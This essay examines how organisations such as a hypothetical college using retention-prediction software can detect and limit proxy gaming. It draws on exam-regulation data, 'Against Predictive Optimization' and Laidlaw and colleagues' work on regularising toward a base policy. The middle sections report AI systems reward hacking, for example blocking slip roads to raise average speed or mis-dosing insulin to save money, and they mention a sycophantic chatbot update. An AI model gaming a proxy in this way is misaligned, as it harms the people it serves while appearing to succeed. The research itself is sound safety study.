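Monitoring achieves little if nobody can act on the results. Ofqual can require exam boards to take the reference test into account when they set grades, and it publishes its reasons. In maths, 23.9% of pupils reached the standard for grade 7 in 2026, up from 19.9% in 2017. Results in 2019, 2024 and 2025 were also significantly higher than in 2017, but Ofqual made no change in those years. It thought the 2019 rise came from schools getting used to a new exam, and in 2024 and 2025 it wanted more evidence of a lasting trend. In 2026 it required lower grade boundaries, so slightly more pupils got high grades. If the improvement was already real in 2024, some pupils in 2024 and 2025 missed a grade they deserved.

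The English results were harder to judge. The share reaching the standard for grade 4 fell from 69.9% in 2017 to 66.1% in 2026. Ofqual did not adjust grades because it saw no "clear and sustained trend". But in Burge and Benson's figures, the share has been below its 2017 level every year since, and never above 68.3% from 2019 onwards. Someone could reasonably call that a sustained fall. Harrow Creek can reduce such arguments by writing down its rule before it sees any results. For example, it might suspend its retention target if scores are at least 3 points below the first year's for two years running.

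The rule should be applied by someone whose budget doesn't depend on retention. The academic dean might be suitable, but not the head of admissions. The college also needs a contract that lets it switch the software off without the vendor's consent, and a rule for whom advisers should call the day after it does so. Whoever decides must be free to overrule popular results, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update.

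### Reading a three-year record

Suppose that Harrow Creek has followed this plan for three years, testing 392 students each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course completion, students with the software | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| Course completion, holdout group | 59% | 67% | 74% |
| Average test score, all entrants | 62 | 62 | 59 |

Completion has risen by 15 points, but it rose just as much in the holdout group, so the software probably isn't the cause. The fall in test scores between the first and third years is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. Something that affected both groups seems to have made courses easier to pass without increasing what students learn.

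Other combinations would suggest different explanations.

| Completion | Test scores | Likely explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Students are learning more, or the college has admitted stronger ones | Entrants' school grades, and whether test questions have leaked |
| Up | Level | Passing is easier, or the college has stopped withholding credit over unpaid bills | A blind re-marking of old and new exams |
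| Up | Down | Passing is easier and students work less, entrants are weaker, or students don't take the test seriously | Study hours, entrants' school grades and the effort questionnaire |
| Level | Down | Students are learning less and course marks don't reflect it | Whether AI is doing students' coursework |
| Down | Up | Marking is stricter, and students work harder to pass | Who is now failing, and what happens to them |

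Test scores can stay level even when students benefit. A student who has learned the material but lost her credit over a $400 debt gains a lot when the college changes its policy, but her test score stays the same. The college therefore needs to find out why scores are level before it chooses a remedy.

### Changing the target or adding a measure

If the software is finding the wrong students, the college can change what the software predicts. The best evidence for doing this comes from the health algorithm, whose makers changed its target variable and cut its measured racial disparity by 84%. The change improved the ranking of patients, but nobody showed that it made them healthier.

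A college could predict who will benefit from a call instead of who will leave. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* finds large potential gains from this, partly because it simulates estimates of benefit that may be more accurate than real data allow. Its datasets often held too little information to learn reliably who benefits. Choosing people by risk still tended to do better than choosing them at random, so a college with little data may be wise to keep using risk until it has run a trial.

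If the target is sound but incomplete, the college can add a second measure. England's reference test, for example, has no consequences for pupils and helps regulators interpret a test that has many. But it covers only two subjects, about a fifth of the selected pupils don't take it, and it hasn't been shown to improve teaching. A second measure also catches only the problems that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy won't catch a different fault. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a similar point about adding constraints to an AI system's objective. Designers still have to choose the right constraints and weights, which may be as hard as choosing the right objective.

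### Limiting how far a system pursues the proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose keeping the imperfect proxy and penalising a system for departing from past behaviour. Their reinforcement learning method starts from a base policy, which is an existing way of behaving, such as how people drive or give advice. In their method, a measure is a proxy if it correlates with the true goal under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did.

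In one simulation, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. With human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A system that controlled a few of the cars learned to block the slip roads, so traffic on the highway sped up while other drivers waited indefinitely to join it. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation between speed and commuting time in ordinary traffic did not predict the result.

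The remedy is to train the system to maximise:

proxy − λ × √χ²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures the departure from past behaviour:

χ² = sum of (new share² ÷ old share) − 1

The sum runs over every combination of situation and action, and each share is how often that combination occurs. Because the old share is in the denominator, the penalty grows quickly when a system does something that used to be rare. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

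gain in the good ≥ (gain in the proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) ÷ r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the old behaviour, and r is the correlation between proxy and good.

Suppose that Harrow Creek trains an automated adviser to raise retention. The correlation between retention and the good was 0.8 in past conversations, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. The table compares two ways the adviser might raise retention by 0.9 standard deviations, with everything else about the conversations held fixed for simplicity.

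| What the automated adviser does | √χ² | 0.6 × √χ² | Lower limit on the change in the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a payment plan in 88% of conversations, up from 40% | 0.98 | 0.59 | +0.39 |
| Warns that credits may not transfer in 50% of conversations, up from 2% | 3.43 | 2.06 | −1.45 |

Each behaviour becomes 48 percentage points more common, but the penalty for the warnings is 3.5 times as large because human advisers rarely gave them. Under these assumptions, more payment plans must do some good. The warnings might help or harm students, and the past correlation isn't enough to determine which.

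Companies that train chat assistants often use a related penalty, which compares how likely the new and old models are to give the same response. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that in longer tasks the comparison should include the situations a system brings about. In a simulation of diabetes patients, a system rewarded for saving money gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

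The table gives scores on the true goal, where higher is better.

| Simulation | Existing behaviour | Proxy without a penalty | Proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

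The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four cases. Training with it produced more than four-fifths of the improvement that training on the true goal did in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only about a ninth in the pandemic simulation.

These results are probably better than an organisation could expect in practice. The researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on the true goal, which a real organisation can't fully observe. The theory gives a value for the penalty strength, λ, but calculating it requires knowing the correlation between the proxy and the good. For the chatbot, the "true goal" was the score from a larger automated grader, not people's considered judgement. The method also doesn't guarantee improvement over existing behaviour.

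Existing behaviour may also be part of the problem. The proof covers only systems restricted to actions the base policy sometimes took. If Harrow Creek's advisers had never helped anyone transfer, an automated adviser trained this way could not help Irene either.

### Dropping the reward or the individual prediction

Harrow Creek could stop rewarding staff for retention but keep using the scores to offer help. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this, since advisers on a fixed salary have no financial reason to neglect work that nobody measures. Georgia State's results in the MAAPS trial suggest that data-based advising can help students when a college follows it up well. But the state had tied some of the university's funding to student outcomes, and the trial didn't compare advisers with and without a retention target. Ending the rewards may also change little if advisers have come to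 see every departure as a failure, and the college would still want the tuition.

The most drastic option is to stop predicting individual students' outcomes. The Wisconsin analysis suggests that choosing schools for help instead of individual pupils could produce about as many extra graduates, if the help works equally well either way. A college could avoid individual predictions by putting tutors in the courses that most students fail, or by holding a lottery among everyone who asks for help.

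### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that organisations should normally avoid predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. An early warning system fits this definition, although less closely when an adviser treats the score as one consideration among several.

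They identify seven flaws, which they think designers can't remove without losing what makes these systems attractive.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail for people with high risk scores can make them more likely to reoffend |
| The target variable differs from the good | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Conditions in use differ from those in the training data | In some places that use one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
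| Individual lives are hard to predict | Epic claimed that its sepsis model scored 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, but an outside study found 0.63 |
| Technical fixes can't remove unfairness between groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a well-calibrated score can't generally give both the same rate of false alarms |
| A proper appeals process uses up the savings | A Dutch system with no adequate way to appeal wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
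| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to protect their own |

Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples of such systems and examined eight in detail, including EAB's Navigate. They note that Navigate's target varies between colleges, from enrolment the following autumn to graduation at any time. They had concrete evidence that two of the seven flaws applied to Navigate, and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other five.

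"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default. It argues that developers should have to explain how they avoid each flaw, rather than critics having to prove harm, and it lists 27 questions for developers to answer. The abstract of the published version (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) states the thesis less strongly, saying that these concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

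The case for shifting the burden of proof is strong, because vendors have the data and outsiders usually don't. Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version of its model only after an outside study and critical news reports. The claim that all seven flaws apply everywhere is weaker, because more than half of the 56 judgements about the eight systems rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. That secrecy is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular tool has a particular flaw.

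They also accept that the need for justification depends on the stakes, how much choice people have, and whether the system offers an opportunity or imposes a burden. Students can ignore an adviser who calls to offer a payment plan. If a college used the same scores to decide whom to push out before the official count, as Mount St. Mary's hoped to do with its survey, students would have far more to lose, and the presumption against the system should be much stronger.

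### Comparing the software with the rule it replaces

The main reply is that an organisation that cannot help everyone has to choose somehow, and its existing method may be worse. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), by Johnson and Zhang, points out that American social services seldom leave this choice entirely to individual staff. Officials decide which characteristics matter, turn measurements such as income into categories, and write rules that give some categories priority. The paper examines housing voucher waiting lists and school funding formulas, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the drawbacks of such rules.

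Liu and colleagues describe how priorities for housing vouchers combine local ties and health needs with older notions of who deserves help, without a clear aim for what the housing should achieve. They also cite New Jersey, where pretrial detention fell by 67% after the state voted to replace judges' discretion over it with an algorithmic assessment. The drop is at best suggestive evidence of the assessment's effect, since wider justice reforms often accompany such tools and could account for much of the change.

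Wang and colleagues concede that manual rules are often crude, that agencies rarely test them, and that organised groups can lobby for special treatment. They answer that agencies could test the rules, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. Their best example is the American rollout of COVID-19 vaccines. A model could have ranked everyone by their risk of death, but officials gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people. People could understand these rules, argue about them and estimate when their turn would come. Wang and colleagues don't calculate whether a ranking by risk would have saved more lives, so the example supports their case more strongly on fairness and openness than on results.

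Both sides have a point, and a college can act on both by testing the software against a written rule. *A Baseline that Matters* proposes using manual categories as the standard comparison for algorithms in social policy. Harrow Creek's old rule has obvious faults. It triggers a call to a wealthy student who forgot to pay, but not to a student who borrowed from his grandmother to pay on time.

Harrow Creek can begin by comparing two lists of 200 students, one from the software and one from the rule, which costs almost nothing. If 190 names appear on both, the software can change at most ten calls, and the college would probably do better to spend the licence fee on grants. If only 100 names match, the choice matters much more. The advisers should then look at the students who appear on only one list, and the college should join with others to run a trial, because 100 students on each side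 are too few to show which list leads to better results.
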